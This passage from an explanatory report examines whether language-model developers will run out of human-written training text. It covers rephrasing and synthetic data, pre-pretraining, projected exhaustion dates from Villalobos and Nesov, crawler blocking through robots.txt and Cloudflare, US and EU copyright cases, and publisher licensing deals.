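Hiding random tokens gave an autoregressive model nearly all of diffusion's advantage. Dropout, a standard kind of regularization that switches off random parts of the network during training, did even better. Ni and colleagues also tried dropout and noisy inputs on autoregressive models, and report that these helped but did not close the gap with diffusion. The comparison by Gao and colleagues instead favored the autoregressive model, because the diffusion model got no extra regularization.

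Xu and colleagues compared diffusion and autoregressive models with 257 million parameters, trained on 100 million unique tokens. With the usual weight decay, they reproduced diffusion's lead, with a loss of 3.60 against 3.88. Strong weight decay lowered the loss to 3.48 for the diffusion model and 3.42 for the autoregressive one. The loss reported for a diffusion model is an upper limit on its true loss, so the two were about level. Most of the reported advantage therefore seems to come from weak regularization of the autoregressive models. This small test doesn't establish whether diffusion would keep its lead on 10 billion tokens of code.

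### Rewriting text

A model can also restate a passage in other words before the next model trains on it, a method called rephrasing. For Kimi K2, Moonshot had a model rewrite documents in various styles and from different points of view. This model rewrote long documents in pieces, with the earlier text as context, to avoid losing information, and software then joined the pieces. A final check compared the meaning of each new version with the original.

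*Kimi K2* directly compares rewriting text with repeating it. Moonshot continued training an early version of the model in three ways and tested each resulting model on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions.

| Training text | Epochs | Correct answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original wiki text | 10 | 23.76 |
| Text rewritten once | 10 | 27.39 |
| Text rewritten ten times | 1 | 28.94 |

Rewriting the text once accounted for 3.6 of the 5.2 points gained, even though the model was still trained on the same words ten times. Using ten different versions added only another 1.6 points. The rewritten text may have stated facts more clearly, or the rewriting model may have added facts that weren't in the original. In the actual training data, Moonshot rewrote each collection at most twice. It lists factual errors, unintended toxic content and the difficulty of covering many subjects as unsolved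 problems.

Qin and colleagues got a less favorable result for rewriting. They had a model with 1.7 billion parameters rewrite web documents as questions, mathematics, FAQs or tables, up to 16 times each. At 20 unique tokens per parameter, rewriting worked better than repetition for models with fewer than about 50 million parameters, but worse for those with more than about 190 million. Extrapolating from these runs, they expect rewriting to be ineffective for models with seven billion parameters or more.

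Kimi K2 has 32 billion active parameters, so the two results conflict, but they measure different things. Moonshot tested whether the model remembered facts, while Qin and colleagues measured how well a model predicted ordinary documents, which don't look much like FAQs and tables. Qin and colleagues also used a small model to do the rewriting, and it may have lost or garbled information. Rewriting is probably most useful for teaching facts from good sources, and its value as a general substitute for web text is less certain.

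Rewriting also takes compute, which Qin and colleagues left out of their totals. Their rewriting model uses about 3.4 billion FLOP to produce a token, and training their largest model on that token takes 3.6 billion. Rewriting therefore nearly doubles the compute if only one model trains on the result. It adds proportionally much less if a developer reuses the text for many models or trains a much larger one on it.

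### Other text written by models

Some developers already pretrain on trillions of synthetic tokens, and Qin and colleagues cite several studies that found large benefits. In 2024, Maini and colleagues made pretraining about three times faster by rewriting web pages in structured styles. In 2025, Kang and colleagues reported speedups of five to ten times when about 30 percent of the training data was rewritten text. Other researchers have generated text to fill gaps in a model's knowledge, or learned the relationships between documents and used them to write new ones.

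A fivefold speedup means that the model reaches the same quality with less training, not that the developer needs only a fifth as much human text. Part of the benefit may come from human text that the new model never sees directly, because a strong model can pass on what it learned from its own, much larger training set. This helps a smaller developer who uses someone else's strong model more than it helps a company already training the strongest one.

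Kim and colleagues tested generated text that contained no outside information. They trained a model with 300 million parameters on their 200 million tokens and had it generate new text without any prompt. A second model of the same size, trained on a mixture of the human and generated text, clearly outperformed the first. It did about as well as they predicted for an infinitely large single model with strong weight decay. The gain must therefore have come from getting more out of the original 200 million tokens. Keeping the human text in the mixture also avoided model collapse.

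### Training first on data that is not language

Some researchers have tried to reduce the amount of text a model needs by training it on artificial patterns before any language, which is called pre-pretraining. For example, a model might first learn to match nested brackets, in the hope that this later helps it follow nested clauses. A simple program can generate unlimited amounts of such data.

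Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Pre-Pretraining*, tested pre-pretraining, which means training a model on artificial data before web text. Their artificial data were brackets, grids of cells that change according to a fixed rule, and an invented language of names and values that the model has to look up. With 100 million tokens of web text and 10¹⁸ FLOP of compute, using 1, 5 or 10 percent of the compute on artificial data always gave a higher loss on web text than using all of it on more epochs of the web text. Pre-pretraining also did not help when web text was plentiful, or when they trained a model with 881 million parameters on 50 billion tokens.

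Earlier studies had reported gains, including up to 8.6 percent lower perplexity with the grids. Stern and colleagues reproduced one such experiment and found a 5.4 percent improvement, but it depended on the parameters' random starting values. Better starting values improved the model without pre-pretraining more than the one with it, which eliminated the difference.

Models also forgot the artificial patterns once they began to train on language. Mixing the same data in throughout training prevented this but did not significantly improve their language. Pre-pretraining on brackets and grids did help models that had only 50 or 100 million tokens of text, when it used additional compute rather than part of the existing compute budget. The benefit was gone by one billion tokens, so the method might be worth trying for a language with as little text as Northern Sotho, but not for English.

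## Projected dates of exhaustion

The best-known forecast is that the stock will be exhausted in about 2028, meaning that one training run would use the whole effective stock. The text would still exist, a point that news coverage often blurred. For example, the headline of the Associated Press report by O'Brien (2024), *AI 'gold rush' for chatbot training data*, said that chatbots could run out of human-written text "as early as 2026", the early end of the forecast's range.

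### The effective stock

Villalobos and colleagues start with the 510 trillion tokens of the indexed web and keep 10 to 40 percent. They then multiply by three to five to allow for repeated epochs. By the formula of Muennighoff and colleagues, a gain of three to five takes about three to six epochs. Using the midpoint of each range on a logarithmic scale gives:

510 trillion × 0.2 × 3.9 ≈ 400 trillion tokens

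The published estimate is about 300 trillion tokens, lower than the 400 trillion given here. In their summary of the forecast, Villalobos and colleagues say that repeating data increases the effective stock by a factor of two to five. Using the geometric midpoint of that range, 3.2, lowers the result to 320 trillion. The difference between 300 and 400 trillion is small compared with the 90 percent interval, which runs from 100 to 1,000 trillion.

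That interval is plausible. If the three inputs vary independently, their combined uncertainty is a little under fourfold in each direction. About three-quarters of the variance comes from the size of the indexed web, so a better count of web pages would improve the estimate more than a better measure of text quality.

### Demand and the crossing point

Villalobos and colleagues projected demand in two ways and gave the projections equal weight. One assumes that training datasets keep growing at their past rate, a factor of 2.4 a year, from about 10 trillion tokens in 2024. The other projects the compute of the largest training runs and converts it into tokens with the square-root rule, at 20 tokens per parameter.

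Both are easy to approximate by hand. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that training compute was growing about fourfold a year, which doubles the compute-optimal dataset each year. The compute column below starts in March 2023 with GPT-4, whose compute-optimal dataset at 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP would be 8.4 trillion tokens.

| Start of year | Past growth in datasets (trillion tokens) | Growth in compute (trillion tokens) |
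|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 10 | 15 |
| 2025 | 24 | 29 |
| 2026 | 58 | 58 |
| 2027 | 138 | 117 |
| 2028 | 332 | 233 |
| 2029 | 796 | 466 |

The first projection reaches 300 trillion tokens at the end of 2027 and 400 trillion in early 2028. The second reaches those levels in mid-2028 and late 2028. The stock also grows by 5 percent a year, which delays exhaustion by only three or four months. The published median date of exhaustion is 2028, with an 80 percent interval from 2026 to 2032.

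Villalobos and colleagues expect a training run on the whole stock to take about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Rearranging the square-root rule gives C = 6D²/20, so 400 trillion tokens correspond to 4.8 × 10²⁸ FLOP and 300 trillion to 2.7 × 10²⁸. Their estimate is therefore closer to the figure for 400 trillion. Growth in the stock may explain this, since 320 trillion tokens in 2024 would become about 390 trillion by 2028.

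Epoch AI's longer report on the limits to scaling, published two months later, gave a similar date. According to The Decoder's summary, developers would hit a data wall for text in about five years, around 2029.

### Why a bigger stock buys little time

Because demand grows exponentially, even a large error in the stock shifts the date only slightly. If the stock is k times larger and datasets grow by a factor of g each year, the delay in years is:

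delay = log k / log g

If datasets grow 2.4-fold a year, doubling the stock delays exhaustion by log 2 / log 2.4, or 0.8 years, and a tenfold larger stock delays it by 2.6 years. The growth rate affects the date much more, as the table shows for datasets that start at 10 trillion tokens in January 2024.

| Growth per year | Datasets reach 300 trillion tokens | Delay from doubling the stock |
|---|---|---|
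| 3.7 times | mid-2026 | 0.5 years |
| 2.4 times | late 2027 | 0.8 years |
| 2 times | late 2028 | 1 year |
| 1.5 times | mid-2032 | 1.7 years |

The rate in the top row is Epoch AI's figure for all notable language models, not just the largest.

The table also shows that at 2.4-fold growth in demand, even a stock of 1,000 trillion tokens would last only until 2029. The late end of the forecast, 2032, therefore requires demand to grow more slowly.

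Other sources of text would delay exhaustion even less. Books and other long documents would add roughly 30 percent to the filtered web, public code 5 percent, and transcripts of YouTube speech perhaps 10 percent. Obtaining all of them would give a developer about five more months at 2.4-fold growth. Images, video and audio could triple the supply, according to The Decoder's summary, but that would delay exhaustion by only 15 months. Recent experiments also suggest that images do little to improve a model's language skills.

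By the same arithmetic, the date would come 0.8 years earlier if website owners and courts made half of the stock unavailable.

### Overtraining

The median exhaustion date of 2028 assumes compute-optimal training, but many developers overtrain. By the square-root rule, fivefold overtraining requires 2.2 times as much text, and hundredfold overtraining requires ten times as much. If compute-optimal datasets double every year, demand reaches the limit 1.2 years sooner with fivefold overtraining and 3.3 years sooner with hundredfold overtraining. These estimates agree with the published exhaustion dates of 2027 and 2025.

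Nobody has disclosed a 2025 training run that used 300 trillion tokens, and hundredfold overtraining was always the least likely case. It comes from the most extreme version of the profit-maximizing model, which leaves out the cost of gathering data. That cost should rise as new text becomes scarce, making overtraining less attractive.

Exhausting the stock through overtraining would also limit further scaling much less. At 2,000 tokens per parameter, a run of only 4.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP would use 400 trillion tokens. The developer could then train larger models on the same text, and compute could grow a hundredfold before the ratio fell to the Chinchilla level of 20.

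### The 2022 forecast

The original 2022 version of the study predicted that high-quality text would run out before 2026. Epoch AI's *Will we run out of ML data?*, a summary published at the time, gives dates for each type of data, with 90 percent intervals in parentheses.

| Stock | Projected from past growth | Projected from compute |
|---|---|---|
| High-quality text | 2024 (2023 to 2025) | 2024 (2023 to 2025) |
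| Low-quality text | 2032 (2028 to 2039) | 2040 (2034 to 2048) |
| Images | 2046 (2037 to 2062) | 2038 (2032 to 2049) |

Villalobos and colleagues defined high-quality text as books, news, scientific papers, code, Wikipedia and selected web pages. They estimated how much digitized text existed in books, papers and public code, and assumed that these three sources made up 30 to 50 percent of a good dataset. This gave a total of 9 trillion words, or about 11 trillion tokens, with a range of roughly 6 to 21 trillion.

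Datasets reached that size on time. Llama 3 passed the central estimate in April 2024 with 15 trillion tokens, and Qwen3 passed the top of the range a year later with 36 trillion, although some of its text was synthetic. The forecast failed because developers found much more usable text than predicted.

Two findings from 2023 led to the revision. The RefinedWeb results raised the estimate of good text fivefold, and the four-epoch rule raised the effective stock by another factor of two to five. Together these changes raise the estimate from 10 trillion tokens to between 100 and 250 trillion. The rest of the increase, to 300 trillion, probably came from a larger estimate of the size of the web.

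A thirtyfold increase in the estimated stock moved the median exhaustion date by only four years, from 2024 to 2028, partly because the estimated growth in demand also rose. In 2022, Villalobos and colleagues estimated that language datasets doubled every 15.8 months, or grew about 1.7 times a year. At that rate, datasets would take more than six years to grow from 10 to 300 trillion tokens, compared with less than four at the later estimate of 2.4 times a year.

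### Nesov's argument about sparse models

Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI scaling on the forum LessWrong, argued in *Slowdown After 2028* (2025) that text could run short sooner because large models are now mixtures of experts. Nesov estimated that a frontier training run in 2026 would need about 400 trillion tokens, which is the whole effective stock.

The argument relies on experiments in *Parameters vs FLOPs* (Abnar, Shah and colleagues, 2025) with mixture-of-experts models that had between 0 and 98 percent of their experts inactive for each token. At a fixed compute budget, sparser models had a lower loss. The best of them had more parameters in total but fewer active ones, which left compute for training on more tokens.

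From their results, Nesov calculated that a model using one in eight of its experts needs about three times as many tokens per active parameter as a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token. A model using one in 32 needs about six times as many. For the dense model, Nesov used the 40 tokens per parameter that Meta had measured for Llama 3.1, instead of Chinchilla's 20. The model using one in 32 experts would therefore need about 240 tokens per active parameter.

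The compute estimate comes from a data center in Abilene, Texas, that was due to have 400,000 to 500,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in 2026. Together they could perform about 1.1 × 10²¹ FLOP per second. At 40 percent of that speed for three and a half months, they would complete 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The number of tokens follows from D = √(rC/6):

√(240 × 4 × 10²⁷ / 6) = 4 × 10¹⁴, or 400 trillion tokens

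The arithmetic is correct. The table gives the result for other ratios and for 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, the compute Nesov expected from the largest training systems of 2028.

| Tokens per active parameter | Tokens for 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP (trillion) | Tokens for 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP (trillion) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 (Chinchilla) | 115 | 408 |
| 40 (dense, Llama 3.1) | 163 | 577 |
| 120 (one in eight experts) | 283 | 1,000 |
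| 240 (one in 32 experts) | 400 | 1,414 |

Nesov suggested repeating a dataset of 40 trillion tokens five times to supply 200 trillion of the tokens needed for the 2026 run. The 2028 run would require repeating 100 trillion tokens 14 times, which Nesov doubted would work well. By the formula of Muennighoff and colleagues, those 14 epochs would be equivalent to about 970 trillion fresh tokens, a third less than the run would need.

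The ratio of 240 is the weakest part of the argument. Abnar and colleagues used at most 10²¹ FLOP per model, so applying their result to a run of 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP extrapolates it by a factor of four million. Multiplying their sixfold increase by Meta's ratio also assumes that sparsity has the same effect for different text.

The 97 percent sparsity in Nesov's example is realistic, though. DeepSeek-V4-Pro uses about one in 33 of its parameters for each token, and Kimi K3 about one in 27. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal*, which reports experiments at Amazon, also confirms that sparser models do better when only FLOPs are counted. In practice, sparsity is limited because very sparse models spend more time moving data between chips. On 512 chips, the sparsest design took 1.7 times as long per FLOP as the densest. In a smaller example, a cluster could not complete the planned compute in time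 once more than 96 percent of the parameters were inactive. That limit is close to Nesov's 97 percent, so it hardly weakens the argument.

The size of the model is a more serious problem. A run of 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP on 400 trillion tokens implies 1.7 trillion active parameters. If one in 32 parameters is active, the full model would have around 50 trillion. Kimi K3, one of the largest open models, has 2.8 trillion. Abnar and colleagues found that when the total number of parameters is fixed, the best share of inactive parameters falls as the compute budget grows. A developer limited to 10 trillion parameters might therefore activate a quarter of them, and the same compute would process about 270 trillion tokens.

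Developers can also partly adapt to a shortage of text by training denser models, which *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks* (2025) recommends when data is limited. The paper reports that sparsity helps models memorize facts, but that reasoning peaks at about 20 tokens per parameter and gets worse when the ratio is too low. If that ratio counts all parameters, Nesov's model would have only about eight tokens per parameter.

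A reader of Nesov's essay raised a different objection, suspecting that a dataset of tens of trillions of tokens already repeats the same ideas in different words, so repeating it would help less than it did in the small experiments. Someone replied that ordinary scaling laws already include these diminishing returns, and that new text keeps helping even when it is unoriginal. Another reader explained that some facts appear only once in hundreds of billions of tokens, so a model needs more text to see them often enough to learn them. Nobody has tested how many times a dataset of that size can be usefully repeated.

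Nesov is probably right that sparse models need more text than the 2024 forecast assumed, but how much more is uncertain. Compared with the Chinchilla ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio of 240 raises demand 3.5 times and brings the exhaustion date forward by a little under two years, to late 2026 or early 2027. Halving the ratio to 120 would reduce the tokens needed by only 29 percent.

A later forum comment, *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws*, is more cautious. It predicts some trouble for training runs with 2026 compute and a lot for runs with 2028 to 2030 compute, but does not treat exhaustion by 2030 as highly certain. Nearly all the public research on data efficiency assumed unlimited text, and AI companies that spend years looking for ways around a shortage may find some.

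### The forecast in December 2026

The largest published training run is still Llama 4 Scout's 40 trillion tokens, well below the 120 trillion or so that the 2024 projection gives for December 2026. If the forecast is rerun from 40 trillion tokens in 2026, with datasets growing 2.4 times a year, they will reach 400 trillion in 2.6 years. That means mid-2028 if the count starts in January 2026 and mid-2029 if it starts in December. At 1.5 times a year, it would take 5.7 years, until around 2032.

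Published token counts come mainly from developers who do not train the largest models, so compute is a useful second check. According to Epoch AI, the largest known training run is that of Grok 4, from 2025, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. At 20 tokens per parameter, it would have needed 41 trillion tokens, almost the same as the largest published count. If half of the compute went to reinforcement learning, the estimate falls to 29 trillion, which would make the projected exhaustion date about five months later.

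The growth of compute since then is less certain. Epoch AI estimates that compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. But its page *AI scaling*, updated in November 2026, reports slower growth in hardware. The record for computing capacity in a single data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown 3.3-fold a year, and the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year.

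| Starting point | Growth in compute per year | Growth in text per year | Reaches 400 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 trillion tokens, 2026 | not used | 2.4 times | 2028 to 2029 |
| 40 trillion tokens, 2026 | not used | 1.5 times | about 2032 |
| 41 trillion tokens, mid-2025 | 5 times | 2.2 times | 2028 |
| 41 trillion tokens, mid-2025 | 3.3 times | 1.8 times | 2029 |
| 41 trillion tokens, mid-2025 | 2.5 times | 1.6 times | 2030 |

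The original median of 2028 still looks reasonable, but only if the largest runs keep growing as fast as they have since 2020. If they grow only as fast as the biggest data centers, 2029 is more likely. Exhaustion in 2026 now looks unlikely with compute-optimal training, since it would require an undisclosed run about a hundred times larger than Grok 4. With heavy overtraining or a very sparse model, a run of about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP could be enough, but no developer has disclosed one of that size.

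Slower growth in spending could push the date much later. Nesov expects spending on training systems to stop growing by about 2029 unless AI is a transformative commercial success. Compute would then grow only because chips became cheaper, by about 40 percent a year, and demand for text would grow by 18 percent a year. If the largest run in 2029 used half of the effective stock, the largest run would use all of it four years later, or about six years later if the stock kept growing by 5 percent a year.

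## Blocking, copyright and licensing deals

The projected dates are based on the assumption that all public text is available for training. But many website owners now block the programs that collect it. Some publishers are suing AI companies over past use of their text, and others are selling access to theirs.

### How site owners refuse crawlers

The oldest method is robots.txt, a text file that site owners have used since the 1990s to list crawlers by name and the parts of the site each one should avoid. OpenAI's training crawler is called GPTBot, Anthropic's is ClaudeBot, and Common Crawl's crawler is CCBot. The large AI companies use separate names for crawlers that build a search index and for programs that fetch a page at a user's request, so an owner can refuse training and still appear in AI search results.

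Crawlers can ignore robots.txt, as Mehri, Ebadi and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO*. They cite a controlled study in which crawlers complied less often as the rules became stricter.

Terms of service can be more precise, for example by allowing research but forbidding commercial training. Most crawlers ignore them, so the terms matter mainly in court. Login walls and paywalls block any crawler without an account, but they also turn away many human readers.

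Network blocking is harder for crawlers to ignore. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for more than 20 percent of web domains, can check each request before it reaches the site and return an error instead of the page. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) reports that the company began blocking AI crawlers by default in July 2025. The paper also cites Cloudflare data that help explain why site owners wanted this. In mid-2025, Google's search crawler fetched about 14 pages for every visitor Google sent to a site, while the ratio was 1,700 to one for OpenAI and 73,000 to one for Anthropic. Cloudflare has an interest in these figures because it sells blocking tools, but the gap is very large. Roger Lynch, then chief executive of the magazine publisher Condé Nast, called the new policy "a game-changer for publishers" in a 2025 Cloudflare press release.

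Some crawlers collect pages for both search and training, which makes it hard to block one use without the other. In July 2026, Lee and Becker's *Your site, your rules* announced new defaults at Cloudflare. From September 15, the company would block training crawlers on pages with ads for all new domains. Customers who blocked training would also block Googlebot, Bingbot and Applebot, which Cloudflare classes as both search and training crawlers. Few sites can do without a place in Google's results. On September 15, Cloudflare's *Have it both ways* (2026) presented controls that let site owners refuse training and stay in search results. The controls were developed around a shared model with Apple, Google and Microsoft.

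### The 2024 audit

*Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) is the most detailed measurement of these refusals. It was produced by the Data Provenance Initiative, a grass-roots group that audits AI datasets, and covers websites in the open training datasets C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma. The researchers took the 2,000 sites with the most tokens in each dataset, 3,950 in total after accounting for overlaps, and added a random sample of 10,000 from the 10.1 million sites that appear in all three. For each site, they collected monthly Internet Archive copies of robots.txt and the terms of service from January 2016 to April 2024.

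A site's tokens counted as restricted if its robots.txt file barred at least one AI organization's crawler from the whole site. By this measure, the restricted share of the three datasets rose from about 1 percent in mid-2023 to between 5 and 7 percent in April 2024. Among the largest sites, the share rose from under 3 percent to between 20 and 33 percent in a year, and for news sites in that group, it rose from 3 percent to nearly 45 percent. Terms of service restricted the use of 45 to 55 percent of all tokens.

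| Group of sites | Restrictive robots.txt (%) | Restrictive terms of service (%) | Paywall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 largest | 38.4 | 64.1 | 31.8 |
| 500 largest | 35.0 | 61.0 | 31.3 |
| 2,000 largest | 26.5 | 51.2 | 24.6 |
| Random sample | 3.4 | 15.7 | 1.6 |

The definition overstates the loss for any single developer. On the largest sites in C4, owners refused OpenAI's crawlers for 25.9 percent of tokens, Anthropic's and Common Crawl's for 13.3 percent each, Google's AI crawler for 9.8 percent and Meta's for 4.1 percent. Some of these differences are probably accidental, since owners have to know and list each crawler's name. For example, 4.5 percent of sites refused crawler names that Anthropic does not recognize but did not refuse ClaudeBot.

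Longpre and colleagues predicted that robots.txt would restrict another 2 to 4 percent of tokens by April 2025. A later result fits that forecast: Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues had to remove 8 percent of FineWeb-Edu's tokens to comply with the robots.txt files of January 2025 (*Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, 2025).

### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

Newer studies sampled different kinds of sites, so their figures do not form a trend. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) found that 9.5 percent of the sites it examined disallowed Common Crawl's crawler in robots.txt, compared with 4.0 percent that disallowed Googlebot. Mehri and colleagues checked the robots.txt files of 569 startup companies in October 2026 and found that only 3.2 percent disallowed any training crawler. Startups want people to find them, and their pages are mostly marketing and documentation.

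Much of the blocking now happens outside robots.txt. *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* (2026) reports that 13 percent of sites refused training crawlers in robots.txt, but 32 percent denied pages to at least one of eight AI crawlers or agents. Nearly half of those sites denied all eight. Cloudflare and Akamai handled traffic for 49 percent of all sites in the study but accounted for 75 percent of the denials.

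Some of these denials have little to do with AI. Sites behind Akamai also turned away an unknown bot 32 percent of the time, which suggests a general defense against automated visitors. Behind Cloudflare, only 0.9 percent of sites denied the unknown bot, while 27 percent denied the program that fetches pages for ChatGPT users. Sites also denied some requests that the study falsely labeled as coming from Googlebot, so part of the 32 percent may reflect checks for impostors. The share of sites in this sample that deliberately block AI is probably between 13 and 32 percent.

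### What blocking does to the date

Losing text shifts the exhaustion date by the same logarithmic rule as gaining it. If a developer loses a share f of the stock and datasets grow by a factor of g each year, the developer runs out log(1/(1 − f)) / log g years earlier.

| Share of text lost | Comparable figure from the 2024 audit | Date comes earlier at 2.4-fold growth | At 1.5-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
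| 7% | Robots.txt, all sites | 1 month | 2 months |
| 33% | Robots.txt, largest sites | 5.5 months | 1 year |
| 55% | Terms of service, all sites | 11 months | 2 years |
| 90% | None | 2.6 years | 5.7 years |

Even a complete victory for the site owners in the third row would cost less than a year at the faster growth rate.

These figures also assume that developers give up text they already have, but a change to robots.txt affects only later crawls. Common Crawl follows the rules in force when it visits a site and keeps its older copies, so most developers can still train on pages whose owners have since opted out. For *Apertus*, developers instead applied the current robots.txt files to every crawl since 2013 and removed the opted-out sites, losing more text in English than in other languages.

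For everyone else, blocking mostly reduces the supply of new text. The indexed web probably gains 2.5 to 10 trillion usable tokens a year, so blocking a third of that would remove 0.8 to 3.3 trillion. The blocked text would include much of the reporting on recent events, which older archives cannot replace.

### Why the best sites matter more

The share of tokens lost understates the loss of useful text, because the sites that refuse crawlers are unusually good sources. The largest sites in the audit were mostly news outlets, encyclopedias and forums, while the random sample was mostly company websites, personal pages and blogs. A developer who loses 7 percent of all tokens may lose a third of the text from the most important sites.

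Fan and colleagues tested how much excluding opted-out sites hurts a model. They trained one model with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu and an identical one on a version without those sites. The first averaged 42.5 percent on ten tests of general knowledge and reasoning, and the second averaged 42.8 percent. A third model, trained without any articles from 1,158 news publishers, averaged 42.6 percent.

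The effect is small partly because other sites republish the same material. After the filtering, 0.27 percent of documents still shared a long passage with a *New York Times* article, down from 0.35 percent.

The results for medicine were different. Fan and colleagues took a model trained on 1.6 trillion permitted tokens and trained it on another 100 billion, with or without text from medical sites that had opted out. Including the medical text raised the score on questions about biomedical research from 61.4 to 63.0 percent, and on public health and science claims from 44.5 to 46.9 percent. Specialist publishers often have facts that few other sites repeat.

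The experiment probably understates the loss for a frontier model, because a model this small retains few rare facts whatever text it is trained on. Its score of 32 percent on the academic exam MMLU is not far above the 25 percent expected from guessing. The evidence suggests that opt-outs barely affect a model's general language ability but reduce its specialist knowledge, and perhaps its knowledge of recent events.

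### Copyright law in December 2026

In the United States, most copyright disputes over training data are about whether the copying is fair use, a doctrine that allows some copying without permission. Judges weigh four factors, including the purpose of the copying and its effect on the market for the original. AI companies argue that a model learns from text much as a human reader does. Publishers answer that the companies copy their work to build products that compete with it.

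Two federal judges in California ruled for AI companies in June 2025, though neither ruling binds other courts. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, William Alsup found that training on books was fair use, and so was scanning books that the company had bought. But he held that fair use did not cover Anthropic's permanent library of pirated copies. Two days later, in *Kadrey v. Meta*, Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because the authors who sued had not shown enough evidence of harm to their market. He added that training without permission would be illegal in many cases, since a model can flood the market with competing works.

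Anthropic settled the claims over pirated books for $1.5 billion, and a judge approved the settlement in July 2026 (Mills, 2026, *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist*). It covers roughly 500,000 books at about $3,000 each. At 100,000 to 247,000 tokens per book, these books contain 50 to 120 billion tokens, less than half a percent of a 30-trillion-token dataset. The settlement pays for past piracy and gives Anthropic no license for future training, so it is a poor guide to what a court would award for training on lawfully bought books.

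The first appeals court to rule, however, rejected the fair use defense. ROSS Intelligence had used summaries from Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' legal research service, to develop a competing search tool. On September 29, 2026, the Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, held that copyright protects the summaries and that ROSS's use was not fair (Authors Alliance, *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS*, 2026).

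The ruling has clear limits. ROSS's tool answered lawyers' questions with passages from court opinions, according to TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026). It did not write new text, and the court distinguished it from generative AI. ROSS also competed directly with Westlaw, and the judges called the dispute an ordinary copyright case, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Calls Westlaw AI Fight 'Ordinary Copyright Case'*. Madigan (2026), writing for the Copyright Alliance, a rights holders' group, argues in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* that the ruling should still concern generative AI companies facing copyright suits. Authors Alliance, which favors broad fair use, thinks the judges misapplied the rule that nobody can own wording when there are only a few ways to state an idea.

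The biggest cases are still open. *The New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, and a federal court in New York has combined its case with those of other publishers and authors. OpenAI has said that the newspaper's lawsuit is without merit. Tobitt (2026) reports in *Who's suing AI and who's signing latest* that more plaintiffs continue to sue, including the owners of 400 local US titles. Tobitt also reports that a judge let Reddit's case against the AI search company Perplexity go ahead, finding it plausible that Perplexity had conspired to get around access controls. Bypassing a technical barrier may therefore create legal trouble even where a court would consider the training itself fair.

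European Union law gives opt-outs more force. A 2019 directive lets anyone copy lawfully accessible works for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections, unless the rights holder has expressly reserved that use. Reservations for online content must be machine-readable. Research organizations and cultural heritage institutions may mine text for scientific research regardless of any opt-out. The EU's AI Act also requires developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for identifying and respecting reservations.

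It is less clear what counts as a valid reservation. Robots.txt is one candidate. A web standards group published another format in 2024, but it is not on track to become an official standard. Platform defaults are a further problem. If Cloudflare adds a line against AI training to a customer's robots.txt file, the line may not reflect any decision by the site's owner. *Who sets the consent signal?* (2026) examines this problem on five European national webs.

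### Licensing deals

Many publishers would rather be paid for their content than block access to it. The table lists some of the largest deals with reported prices. Most companies have not published their contracts, so the prices come from press reports.

| Seller and buyer | Reported price | Term | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit and Google, 2024 | $60 million a year | Unclear | Training and access to new posts |
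| News Corp and OpenAI, 2024 | Over $250 million in total, partly in credits | 5 years | Training and display in answers |
| HarperCollins and Microsoft, 2024 | $5,000 per book | 3 years | Training |
| *The New York Times* and Amazon, 2025 | $20 to $25 million a year | Several years | Training and display in answers |
| News Corp and Meta, 2026 | Up to $50 million a year | Unclear | Use in Meta's AI products |

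Smaller publishers get much less. Tobitt cites estimates of $5 million a year for OpenAI's deal with the publisher of the *Times of India* and $3 million for its deal with the Indian Express Group. Ehsan (2026) reports in *Anthropic Just Paid a News Publisher for the First Time* that even Anthropic, which had long relied on fair use, made its first paid deal with a news publisher, the Associated Press, in November 2026. Davies (2026) reports in *Condé Nast strikes AI licensing deal with Meta* that the deal is a multi-year one.

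These deals cover very little text by pretraining standards. If News Corp's newspapers together publish 1,000 articles a day, averaging 1,000 tokens each, thirty years of archives would hold about 11 billion tokens, or 0.04 percent of a 30-trillion-token dataset. OpenAI and Meta each pay News Corp around $50 million a year, which would be roughly $4,600 per million tokens. At that price, licensing all 30 trillion tokens would cost about $140 billion a year.

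Reddit's text is much cheaper per token. Reddit reported more than 1 billion posts and 16 billion comments when it went public in 2024. At 100 tokens per post and 40 per comment, that is about 0.74 trillion tokens, or 2.5 percent of the same dataset. Google's payment of $60 million a year is about $80 per million tokens, less than a fiftieth of News Corp's price. Filtering would remove many of the shorter comments, so the price per useful token is higher.

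The difference makes sense if news buyers are paying mainly for current reporting and legal safety. Recent deals support this. Rob Kelly has logged 99 AI licensing deals and finds that training is becoming a smaller part of them (The Media Copilot, *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing*, 2026). Payments under a new collective license, whose first customer is Yahoo, depend on how much an AI product uses an article in its answers and whether it credits the publisher (Deck, *Yahoo becomes first licensee of “Spotify-like” collective AI content licensing model*, 2026). Licenses of this kind don't add to the stock of training data.

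Publishers are also trying to bargain from a common position. *The New York Times* has joined SPUR, a coalition that wants shared standards for AI licensing (Tobitt, 2026, *New York Times among surge of sign-ups to publisher AI coalition SPUR*).

### Paying by the page

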